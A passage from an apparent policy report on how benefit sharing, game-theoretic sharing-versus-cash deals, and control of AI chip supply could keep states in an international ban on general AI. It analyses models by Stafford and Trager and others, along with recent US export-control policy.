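As with nuclear trade, the reward for membership depends on the difference between what members and outsiders can get. For some kinds of AI that difference may be small, because companies seek customers with or without a treaty. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that markets have already produced high rates of use worldwide for certain consumer products.

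Open-weight models make exclusion harder still. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts developing regions' ability to study and adapt advanced AI as an advantage of open release. But a ban that offered access as a reward could not withhold it from a country that already had the weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and accept that stopping people from using these is not feasible.

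The models that companies keep private are also not very far ahead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release many of their strongest models openly, this is also roughly how far open models trail private ones. A ban would largely freeze that gap. Suppose the best private model is worth 10 units a year to a country and the best open one is worth 8. Access to the private model is then an inducement of only 2 units, and if the ban prevents larger models, that access may never be worth more. The inducement would fall to zero if somebody leaked the private weights.

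This objection is weaker for tools that need more than a downloaded model. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that if AI-driven science is left to markets or national security agencies, its value will concentrate in a few rich companies and technologically dominant states. It also suggests that such science may not be fully open because of the risks of biological misuse and self-improving AI. Both predictions could be right despite the evidence of wide consumer use, because a chatbot spreads easily, while an automated laboratory needs equipment, private data and a great deal of computing power. Members would therefore find it easier to exclude outsiders from automated laboratories than from chatbots.

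Members would have less success withholding what the laboratory discovers. Hausenloy and colleagues note that scientific results can be shared with one more country at little or no extra cost. That also makes them hard to keep from outsiders. If a permitted system finds a new drug, an outsider can buy the drug or read the patent. Members could refuse to sell it, but few governments would want to be seen denying people a cure. Withholding some tools would also harm the members themselves. AI that detects new epidemics or cyberattacks protects the provider as well as the recipient, so a threat to withdraw it is hard to believe. Dennis and colleagues cite satellite tracking data, which the United States shares even with China because a collision in orbit could hurt everyone.

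Hardware gives members more control. Even a free model needs chips to run, and the MIRI draft would bar chip sales to outsiders. Members would also have to stop outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet, which Scher and colleagues suggest they could do. Small models would still run on ordinary computers, and an outsider's existing chips would last a few years. But large-scale use would become difficult, so tool AI's value as a reward for membership depends heavily on control of the chip supply.

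A state may not see this as a reward. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. A ban that cut off chip supplies to outsiders and then offered supervised computing to those that joined would look similar. There may be good safety reasons for it, but a government that used to buy chips freely would probably take the offer as a threat.

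Such governments also have reason to doubt that the benefits would arrive. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes a mixed record in other fields. Despite several international agreements, developing countries that provided genetic resources for medical research usually failed to get a share of the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Space exploration has also left many countries behind, despite the UN's call for it to benefit all humankind. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that AI sharing will deepen dependence on the United States and China. Under a ban led by those two countries, the inducement would work partly through that dependence.

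### Tools that help build general AI

Many narrow tools seem safe enough to share. A system that reads X-rays or forecasts harvests will not help anyone train a general model. Dennis and colleagues agree that narrow applications raise fewer concerns about misuse than general-purpose systems do.

Software and engineering tools are more troubling. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies credited AI with a substantial fraction of their code, and the share has grown since. A system that writes good code for a hospital could also write code for a secret AI project. One that helps design ordinary chips might also help design better AI chips, which the MIRI draft would forbid. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether anyone is training a new model than to check that no one is using an existing one for dangerous research. So inspectors might miss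 misuse of a permitted tool even if they could catch every large training run.

Providers can reduce the risk by limiting what the hardware can do. With 2025 methods, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running one. A provider could therefore supply chips joined by slow cables. These chips could run existing models but would be nearly useless for large-scale training. This fits O'Keefe's suggestion of computing capacity reserved for running models. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody had replaced the cables, and new training methods might need less bandwidth.

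Skills are harder to limit because a country keeps them after it leaves the agreement, as it would with training in nuclear fuel production. Even safety research can have this problem. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller, safer model could make the largest existing models much more capable if other developers learned of it. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries.

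Tools also tend to become both more useful and more dangerous as they become more general. If a provider removed every capability with a military or AI research use, what remained might be too little to persuade most governments to change their policy. The safest offers are probably finished results, such as drugs and crop varieties, and narrow tools that stay on the provider's servers. The narrow tools are the better inducement because results are hard to keep from non-members.

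### Keeping pace with what members give up

Members of a ban may be giving up a benefit that keeps growing. Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth. If they are right, a one-time gain from tool AI would soon be worth less than what members forgo. Suppose general AI would add 3 percent to a country's income every year, compounding, while tool AI would raise it by 5 percent once. The forgone gain would pass 5 percent in the second year and reach 34 percent after ten years.

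Tool AI would probably keep improving, but the ban would slow it down. The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, both of which would help self-driving cars and drug discovery. Relaxing these rules would make the tools more valuable to members, but it would also make general AI easier to build and strengthen the temptation to build it.

Tool AI can be worth less than general AI and still keep a state in the ban, because a state that breaks the ban may fail to build general AI. Suppose tool AI adds 1 percent a year to a member's income, again compounding, for a gain of 10.5 percent after ten years. A country with a 20 percent chance of obtaining and controlling general AI could expect an average gain of 6.9 percent from breaking the ban, so it would do better to stay. A country with an 80 percent chance could expect 27.5 percent, far more than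 tool AI would provide. The two options are equally valuable when the chance is about 30 percent.

That calculation leaves out the danger of catastrophe, which would make staying more attractive. It also assumes outsiders get none of the benefits of tool AI. If open models and ordinary trade gave them half, membership would be worth only about 5 percent, and even the country with a 20 percent chance would do better to leave.

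## Sharing technology or paying cash: a formal model of which promise lasts

A government that gives up AI research in return for benefits has to trust that the benefits will continue. The provider may lose interest in supplying them once the recipient has fallen too far behind to compete. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this problem in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, a leading state wants a laggard to stop its research and can offer it either technology or cash. They find that shared technology can sustain a deal where cash cannot, because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

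Their title refers to the nuclear bargain, which they treat as a real example of such a deal. In the model, as in that bargain, only the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. The leader goes on to build it, so the results need some adapting before they apply to a ban.

### The model

Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts a few units ahead. A state that accumulates enough knowledge builds "transformative AI", which ends the race. Nobody knows how much is enough until somebody gets there. Every period has four steps:

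1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, cause an accident, or both. An accident hurts both states, whoever caused it.
3. If a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, the state that made it wins.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much knowledge to share.

Stafford and Trager illustrate the model with these values:

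| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | The gap: how many units the leader is ahead | 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| d | Discount factor | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a given period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery beyond everything yet known is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| φ | Chance that a state doing research causes an accident in a given period | φ × λ = 0.25 |
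| λ | Loss to each state from one accident | (as above) |
| α | Value of one unit of basic knowledge per period | 0.9 |
| τ | What the winner gains in every later period | 1 |
| κ | What the loser loses in every later period | 4 |

The two states split the value of a unit of knowledge equally if both have it, and the leader gets all of it if only the leader has it. Sharing one unit therefore permanently moves α/2, or 0.45 per period, from the leader to the laggard. With d = 0.95, this transfer is worth 8.55 today. Shared knowledge carries no accident risk, because the leader has already tested it.

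Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit, so the gap stays the same. The leader stops sharing once it makes the discovery that produces transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share after an earlier discovery, the deal ends permanently and both states go back to competing, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

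The leader becomes certain of winning, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for the research. Both have fewer accidents. But the laggard is agreeing to lose the race, so the deal has to leave it better off than competing would, even though it would probably lose.

What happens after a breach depends on α. If basic knowledge is valuable enough, the laggard does research no matter how far behind it is, which Stafford and Trager call a perpetual race. If basic knowledge is worth less, the laggard drops out once the gap reaches a certain size, and the race is limited.

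### How far behind the laggard should be

Stafford and Trager find that a deal is easiest when the laggard is far behind, but only if α is low enough. With the other values in the table, the model implies that a very distant laggard gives up without help if α is below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep researching, but the leader would rather share its discoveries than put up with the laggard's accidents. Above 0.5, the leader prefers to keep them to itself, and the two race.

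In the example α is 0.9, so a large gap leads to a race, but a deal is still possible at a smaller gap. The payoffs below follow from the model's rules. They are present values and exclude the value of knowledge the states already have. The leader's payoffs apply just after it makes a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's payoff: deal / race | Leader's payoff: share / refuse | Result |
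|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 26.8 / 23.7 | Laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 26.8 / 26.0 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 26.8 / 27.3 | Leader breaks the deal |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep the 8.55 it would lose by sharing. Both prefer the deal only at a gap of 2. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

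The effect depends on high stakes. If the loser's loss is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader always refuses because losing is no longer bad enough to make the deal worthwhile. Discoveries must also come fairly quickly, each must have a low chance of producing transformative AI, and α must be in a middle range.

A gap of 2 in the model does not correspond to any number of months between the United States and China. Stafford and Trager leave open how governments would measure a unit of knowledge. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. The model's useful result is that the same deal can fail at both ends, with a different party breaking it at each.

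### Why cash can unravel

Suppose the leader pays the laggard every period to do no research, and shares no technology. Each discovery the leader makes widens the gap. In the example, the leader makes four discoveries in ten periods on average, so a gap of 2 grows to about 6, and the laggard's chance of winning a race falls from 24 percent to under 6 percent. The leader then has less to fear from a race, so it will pay less to prevent one.

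This rules out some deals in which the alternative is a limited race. Suppose that the laggard would drop out at a gap of 6. Once the gap reaches 6, the leader can stop paying and the laggard won't respond. At a gap of 5, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end the payments, so it may start racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this, so it stops paying at 4. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the start, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard keeps the money even if it then races.

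Sharing technology avoids this because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays the same. The laggard is as able to race in the fiftieth period as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to share. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works and cash does not when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If discoveries are rare, cash can work even when the alternative is a limited race. The last stage of payments lasts an average of 2.5 periods if the chance of a discovery is 0.4 per period, but 50 periods if the chance is 0.02, which may be long enough to satisfy the laggard.

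Cash can also work where sharing does not, as appears to be the case in the running example if the gap is very large. The laggard would then gain about 2.2 a period from its own research, and the leader would lose about 3.7 a period from the resulting accidents and lost advantage. A payment of 3 a period therefore leaves both better off. Sharing fails at the same gap because the leader loses 8.55 at once for each unit it shares and can't take the unit back. The leader pays cash in small instalments, so it never has as much to save by breaking its promise. Stafford and Trager also note that a laggard that relies on cash becomes less able to rejoin the race after an unexpected event. This makes the outcome safer for the leader but should worry the laggard.

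The political scientist William Spaniel found the same problem in a separate model. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a rival offers concessions to a state that could build nuclear weapons. If the state expects to lose that ability later, the rival cannot credibly promise to keep making them, and the state may build the weapons while it can. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) sets out the opposite case, in which payments last because the recipient would start building if they stopped. A promise of cash therefore lasts about as long as the recipient is able to do what the payer fears.

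This is a problem for the kinds of benefit sharing that looked safest for a ban. Stafford and Trager mention, but don't model, the possibility that a leader could let the laggard use AI through an API without learning how it works. By their reasoning, API access should have the same effect as cash, because the laggard gets the service while its own skills fall behind. The provider would then have less and less reason to keep the service running.

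### When the states can hide what they do

All these results assume that each state sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager relax the assumption in two extensions, one for each side.

In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot profit from a discovery that the leader has not yet shared, because using it openly would reveal the cheating, as would an accident. If the secret research fails, the laggard still receives the leader's technology, so cheating can look attractive, and for some parameter values the leader refuses to share at all. For others, the deal survives with no monitoring of the laggard, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away or when accidents are likely or harmful. The laggard then does better to accept free technology than to fund long and risky research.

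In the other extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard cannot demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader hands over a unit on a fixed schedule, and the deal ends if it misses a delivery. This can also work, but the gap between the two now drifts. A leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share when a delivery is due. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal then collapses even though the leader has not cheated.

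These findings are encouraging, though only one side's conduct is hidden in each extension. Stafford and Trager also accept that real agreements will often need a way to detect large-scale cheating. They are not very worried about a leader secretly moving closer to transformative AI, because the laggard has already conceded it to the leader, but under a ban such progress would be the worst possible breach.

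### When a smaller gap is more dangerous

The deal keeps the gap constant, but a more generous leader might close it. Whether that is wise depends on how hostile the two states are and how capable the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they know how to use it safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up increases the danger to both states.

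If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, the result reverses. The laggard is already cutting corners because it sees no other way to win, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, and those neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating, but a runner slightly further back can win only by taking a short cut.

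Two other models give more reason to worry about near-equality. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close in capability, and compete less when they discover they are far apart. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a mutual race is most likely near parity. Both models have a single round, so they leave out the threat of later punishment that sustains the deal in Stafford and Trager's model. Still, a provider that wants to reward a hostile rival with technology should not assume that equality will make the rival compete less.

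### Applying the model to a ban

Stafford and Trager say that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban on some research may be better for humanity than a sharing deal, but they do not model such a ban. The analysis below does, using their example with a gap of 2 and assuming that the ban also stops the leader.

If both states stop all AI research, neither pays for research, suffers accidents, or wins or loses the race, so each gets 0 on the scale used above. This is better for the laggard than the −2.4 it gets from the sharing deal, which means the leader's restraint is worth more to it than all the technology the leader would have shared.

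The leader is now the one that needs a reason to stay. It would expect about 24.9 from a race and gets 0 under the ban. In the original deal, the laggard's restraint guaranteed the leader a prize, which the ban abolishes. Fear of disaster could replace the prize as a reason to stay, but the leader would prefer that both states stop only if transformative AI also brought each of them an expected loss of at least about 2.8 a period, nearly three times the winner's prize. RAND, an American research institute, modelled the race to general AI and found that incentives would probably continue to favour acceleration.

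Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They model two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high risk restraint remains one but their racing strategy does not. Restraint requires no payments between the firms, but it lasts only until safety research catches up, and a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. The model therefore supports a temporary pause better than an indefinite ban.

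#### Cash lasts longer and sharing becomes riskier

Promises of cash break down in Stafford and Trager's model because the leader keeps advancing. If a ban stops the leader, the laggard does not fall further behind, and the leader's reason to pay need not shrink. Such promises should therefore last longer under a ban, provided the recipient keeps some ability to resume research. A ban that also dismantled the recipient's chips and research teams would make a breakout harder, but would bring back the problem that Spaniel describes.

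Sharing changes in the opposite direction. When the leader advances, handing over one older unit keeps the gap at 2. When the leader has stopped, the same gift reduces the gap to 1, where the laggard expects 1.7 from a race and 0 from the ban, so the reward would give the laggard a reason to leave. This applies to knowledge that helps build general AI. Sharing new medicines would not narrow the gap in the same way.

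The leader would also run out of things to share. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo 2013) studies an expert who trains a novice with no binding contract. The novice can leave at any time with what he has learned, and stays only because there is more to learn. The expert therefore teaches gradually, but his knowledge is finite, so the training must end. The published version (2017) finds that the expert does best by first giving away enough knowledge for the novice to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the efficient output, and making him work for the rest. Unlike an employer who eventually loses a trained worker, members of a ban could not accept the departure of a state that had learned everything the leader knew.

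Continued research into tool AI could replenish the stock. Suppose that the leader may do research that can never produce transformative AI and shares one unit for each discovery, and that any breach starts the original race. At a gap of 2, the leader keeps sharing only if its chance of a discovery is at least about 0.36 a period, or 90 percent of the unrestricted rate. If it expects to lose 2 a period from transformative AI, about 0.26 is enough. Fear of transformative AI can therefore keep the leader sharing when tool research is slower, but a ban that severely restricts research leaves it with little to gain from a sharing deal.

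#### The threat to resume racing

The threat of a renewed race still matters under a ban, but a state that cheats may get a head start. In the example, the laggard loses 4.7 if both states start racing at the same time from a gap of 2. If it gets one period of research before the leader restarts, it gains about 0.1 instead and no longer has a reason to comply.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines this danger in a pause that binds both countries. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The pause freezes the gap, but computing power keeps growing, so a later breakout takes less time. After a two-year pause, it would take 5.7 months.

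Faster breakouts require more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These figures depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration and on computing power doubling every six months. A ban that capped chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, would make the agreement last longer, unless better training methods made up for the missing chips.

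The size of the gap also matters here, but a large gap is not a disadvantage. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a cheater needs a long lead before it can use that lead decisively. The lower end of the Goldilocks effect therefore seems to hold under a ban. The upper end arose because a leader that was sure to win refused to share, and it matters only if the ban relies on what the leader gives.

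Fear of disaster makes the leader more willing to stop, but it can also make the leader's threat to start again less credible. In one version of Gan's model, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so the follower has no punishment to fear. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement at month 10.4. A state that is very afraid of general AI may therefore need a way to respond to cheating without building it.

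Safety research may be the best thing for rivals to share under a ban. Gan finds that the main agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if the follower matches the leader's safety work and both can verify it. In the model, this makes cooperation safer without making the follower any faster at building advanced AI. Real safety research can also help build advanced AI, as Hausenloy and colleagues warned.

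## Chip supply as an inducement that can be withdrawn

AI chips wear out or go out of date within a few years, so a country that relies on AI has to keep buying them. Only a handful of companies can make the best ones, and a few governments can stop those companies from selling. This makes chip supply look like a strong inducement to stay in a ban on general AI, because a member that broke it would lose its next delivery.

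### Who controls the production chain

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic running. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks the production chain is so narrow and complex that a newcomer would find it extremely hard to copy.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few others | United States |
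| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Specialty chemicals | Various suppliers | Japan |
| Logic manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging logic and memory together | TSMC | Taiwan |

No single country contains the whole chip supply chain. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, points out in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that American AI companies depend on Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A lasting cut-off would therefore need several governments to cooperate. Japan and the Netherlands already help the United States restrict sales to China. But the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that they might refuse further help, or relax their existing controls,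 if Washington also restricted chip sales to its allies.

China is trying to build its own version of every step in the chip supply chain. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, SMIC makes the logic chips and CXMT makes the memory.

### Selling chips, renting them out and sharing factories

A provider can sell chips, rent out computing in its own data centres, or help a country build chip factories. These differ in how soon the recipient feels the loss when the provider stops.

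Suppose a member gets computing worth $10 billion a year and would need two years to build general AI if it broke the ban. If it rents the computing, it would lose the full $10 billion in each of those years, a loss worth $17.1 billion today at an annual discount factor of 0.9. If it owns the chips, they would keep working after sales stop. Chips that last five years and are evenly spread in age would leave it with a fifth less computing in the first year and two-fifths less in the second. At the same discount factor, it would lose only about $5 billion, so an end to sales would do little to deter a fast breakout.

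Chips a country already owns also lose value as better ones appear elsewhere. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that had 5 percent of it and could buy no more chips would have 1.5 percent after a year and 0.14 percent after three, even if none of its chips failed. But a ban that capped chip production and restricted research into better designs would slow this growth. Old chips would then stay competitive for longer, and members would need replacements less urgently.

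A chip factory gives the provider the least leverage, because it can keep producing chips for many years. The MIRI draft's default approval of chip sales between members therefore does not cover chipmaking equipment. Otherwise, a country could join the ban, build a chip industry with other members' help, and then leave and keep the equipment. Suppliers could still refuse to service the machines, which would probably reduce the factory's output over time.

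Engineers may be able to make chips easier to withdraw after they are sold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss offline licensing, under which a chip stops working unless its owner gets a new permit. They concede that some hardware controls are not ready to use. Buyers would also have to accept chips that a foreign government could disable, and many would look for another supplier.

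### How denial encourages domestic supply

China began that search years ago. When the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, many Chinese technology companies realised for the first time how suddenly they could lose a chip, an operating system or a whole supply chain, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). China has since been putting close to $100 billion into chipmaking through a state fund, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024.

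That figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures chips' computing power in Nvidia H100 equivalents. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

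American export controls have made China more determined to produce its own chips but have also made this harder. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC probably can't match TSMC's most advanced logic chips this decade. So far, the technical obstacles seem to have outweighed the extra effort, though nobody can know how much China would have invested if the United States had kept selling.

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, still has only an estimated 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's sales to put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*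 (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

But China would not have to match Nvidia to break a ban. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 81,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in under four hours. Nobody knows how much computation general AI would need, but a run a thousand times larger would take only about five months. Huawei's chips would take longer in practice because their software is less mature.

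#### Running models and training them

DeepSeek already relies on Huawei for some of its work. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial customer traffic. Shan and Patel argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that the two companies need each other, since DeepSeek can't buy enough computing elsewhere and Huawei has no frontier developer of its own. They expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

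Training has proved harder. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

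Members of a ban would use chips mainly to run permitted models, so a cut-off would punish them mainly by making that harder. Because Huawei's chips already run models fairly well, losing American chips would be a fairly weak punishment for China, though it would still slow a forbidden training project.

#### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries' data centres. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia,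 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the United States sees a higher risk that chips will end up with forbidden buyers.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects to need 12 months or more per model if it loses all overseas computing. This supports the idea that a provider can do real harm by withdrawing rented computing. But Chinese companies faced this loss without having broken any promise to limit AI, which gives them another reason to turn to Huawei.

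Other countries have fewer alternatives, and for now most would find American-designed chips very hard to replace. CNAS noted that even close American allies were calling for computing that the United States did not control, but Huawei cannot yet offer them much. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply, although TechNode reports that it has begun offering Ascend 950 computing to foreign customers through its cloud service.

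### How steady American terms have been

Chip supply gives a member a reason to comply only if the member expects deliveries to continue for as long as it complies. American policy since 2025 offers little reassurance that they would.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips at all. Most other countries could each import up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if they signed an agreement with Washington. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as giving the most advanced models and large clusters to destinations that accepted safety and security measures.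 Of the recent American policies, the rule came closest to a general system in which countries earned chips by their conduct.

Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also announced a deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The old rule would have allowed most countries no more than a tenth of that number over three years. Separate deals with Saudi Arabia included more than $80 billion of AI investment.

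US policy towards China also changed in January 2026, when the government began considering sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, as described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

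The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule also caused confusion. Quartz (2026) reported that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have bought advanced chips without the required licences. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said the subsidiaries had needed licences all along. But data centres that had received such chips could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*. So a government may not try to take chips back even when it says their sale was unauthorised.

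The United States has also organised a group called Pax Silica to secure the supply chains behind AI. Fifteen countries signed its declaration between December 2025 and June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. One of its main projects is a chip factory in Israel on a 99-year lease. MIRI's draft treats benefits of this kind cautiously because they are hard to take back. Fedasiuk expects the partnerships to last because countries that build their digital infrastructure on American technology would find it expensive to switch. Governments could also see that expense as a reason to avoid depending on American technology.

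| Policy | What the United States offered | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Chips, with limits that depended on the country | Security, reporting and American technology standards |
| Gulf deals, May 2025 | Large numbers of Nvidia chips and AI partnerships | Investment, closer alignment and security measures |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Licences case by case | Sufficient supply at home, testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users |
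| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | A part in shared AI projects | Minerals, energy, money and manufacturing for the supply chain |

The United States did not ask for a halt to general AI in any of these cases, and Pax Silica exists to help build more AI. The policies show that governments will accept conditions in return for chips, but giving up general AI would be a far greater sacrifice than meeting these conditions.

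Frequent changes also make future supply less valuable as an inducement. If a member thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that the provider will stop deliveries for good, however well the member behaves, it expects to lose less by breaking the ban. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected future loss falls from 9 times the yearly value of the chips to about 4.3 times. For chips worth $10 billion a year, that is a drop from $90 billion to about $43 billion. A treaty would probably be steadier than an export rule that one administration can drop, but its members would still have to trust the provider's later governments.

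Providers may also want to use chips to obtain other concessions. Carnegie lists lower tariffs, higher military spending and less investment in China among those that Washington could seek. As with the slack in a trade agreement, a provider cannot use the same leverage twice. A country that had already made such concessions in return for chips would have less reason to give up general AI for the same chips.

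### When fewer chips can do more

A cut-off in chip supply weakens as training methods improve. CNAS cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months, close to the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use. At the eight-month rate, a country whose chips last five years and which can buy no more would have two-fifths of its computing power left after three years, but would need only about 1/23 of the computation to train an equally capable model. It could train such a model about nine times as fast as on the day its supply ended.

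The ban's research restrictions are meant to prevent this. In the example, they would have to keep improvement below about 36 percent a year for the country to lose ground. Secret research inside the country or research by outsiders would make that harder. The MIRI team thinks progress elsewhere could eventually cancel out the coalition's computing advantage, though it expects this to take many years for a country with few chips.

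Better methods would also let a member run more tool AI on the chips it already had, so losing new deliveries would matter less to it. But if demand for tool AI grew quickly enough, the member might still want every chip it could get.

A ban could respond by lowering its limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the training threshold, using tests of what models can do with less computation. MIRI's agreement would let a technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, unless the Executive Council objected. Lower limits would make the ban safer, but they would also give members less freedom to use their chips, making the chips worth less as a reward. In the extreme case, if inspectors could not stop smuggling, members might have to end AI chip production altogether, which would leave them with no new chips to offer.

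### If China is a founding member

Most countries would have no other source of advanced AI chips if both the United States and China were members. The MIRI team argues that a coalition of the two and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the most advanced AI hardware. Chip supply could then give smaller countries, including the Gulf states, a strong reason to stay.

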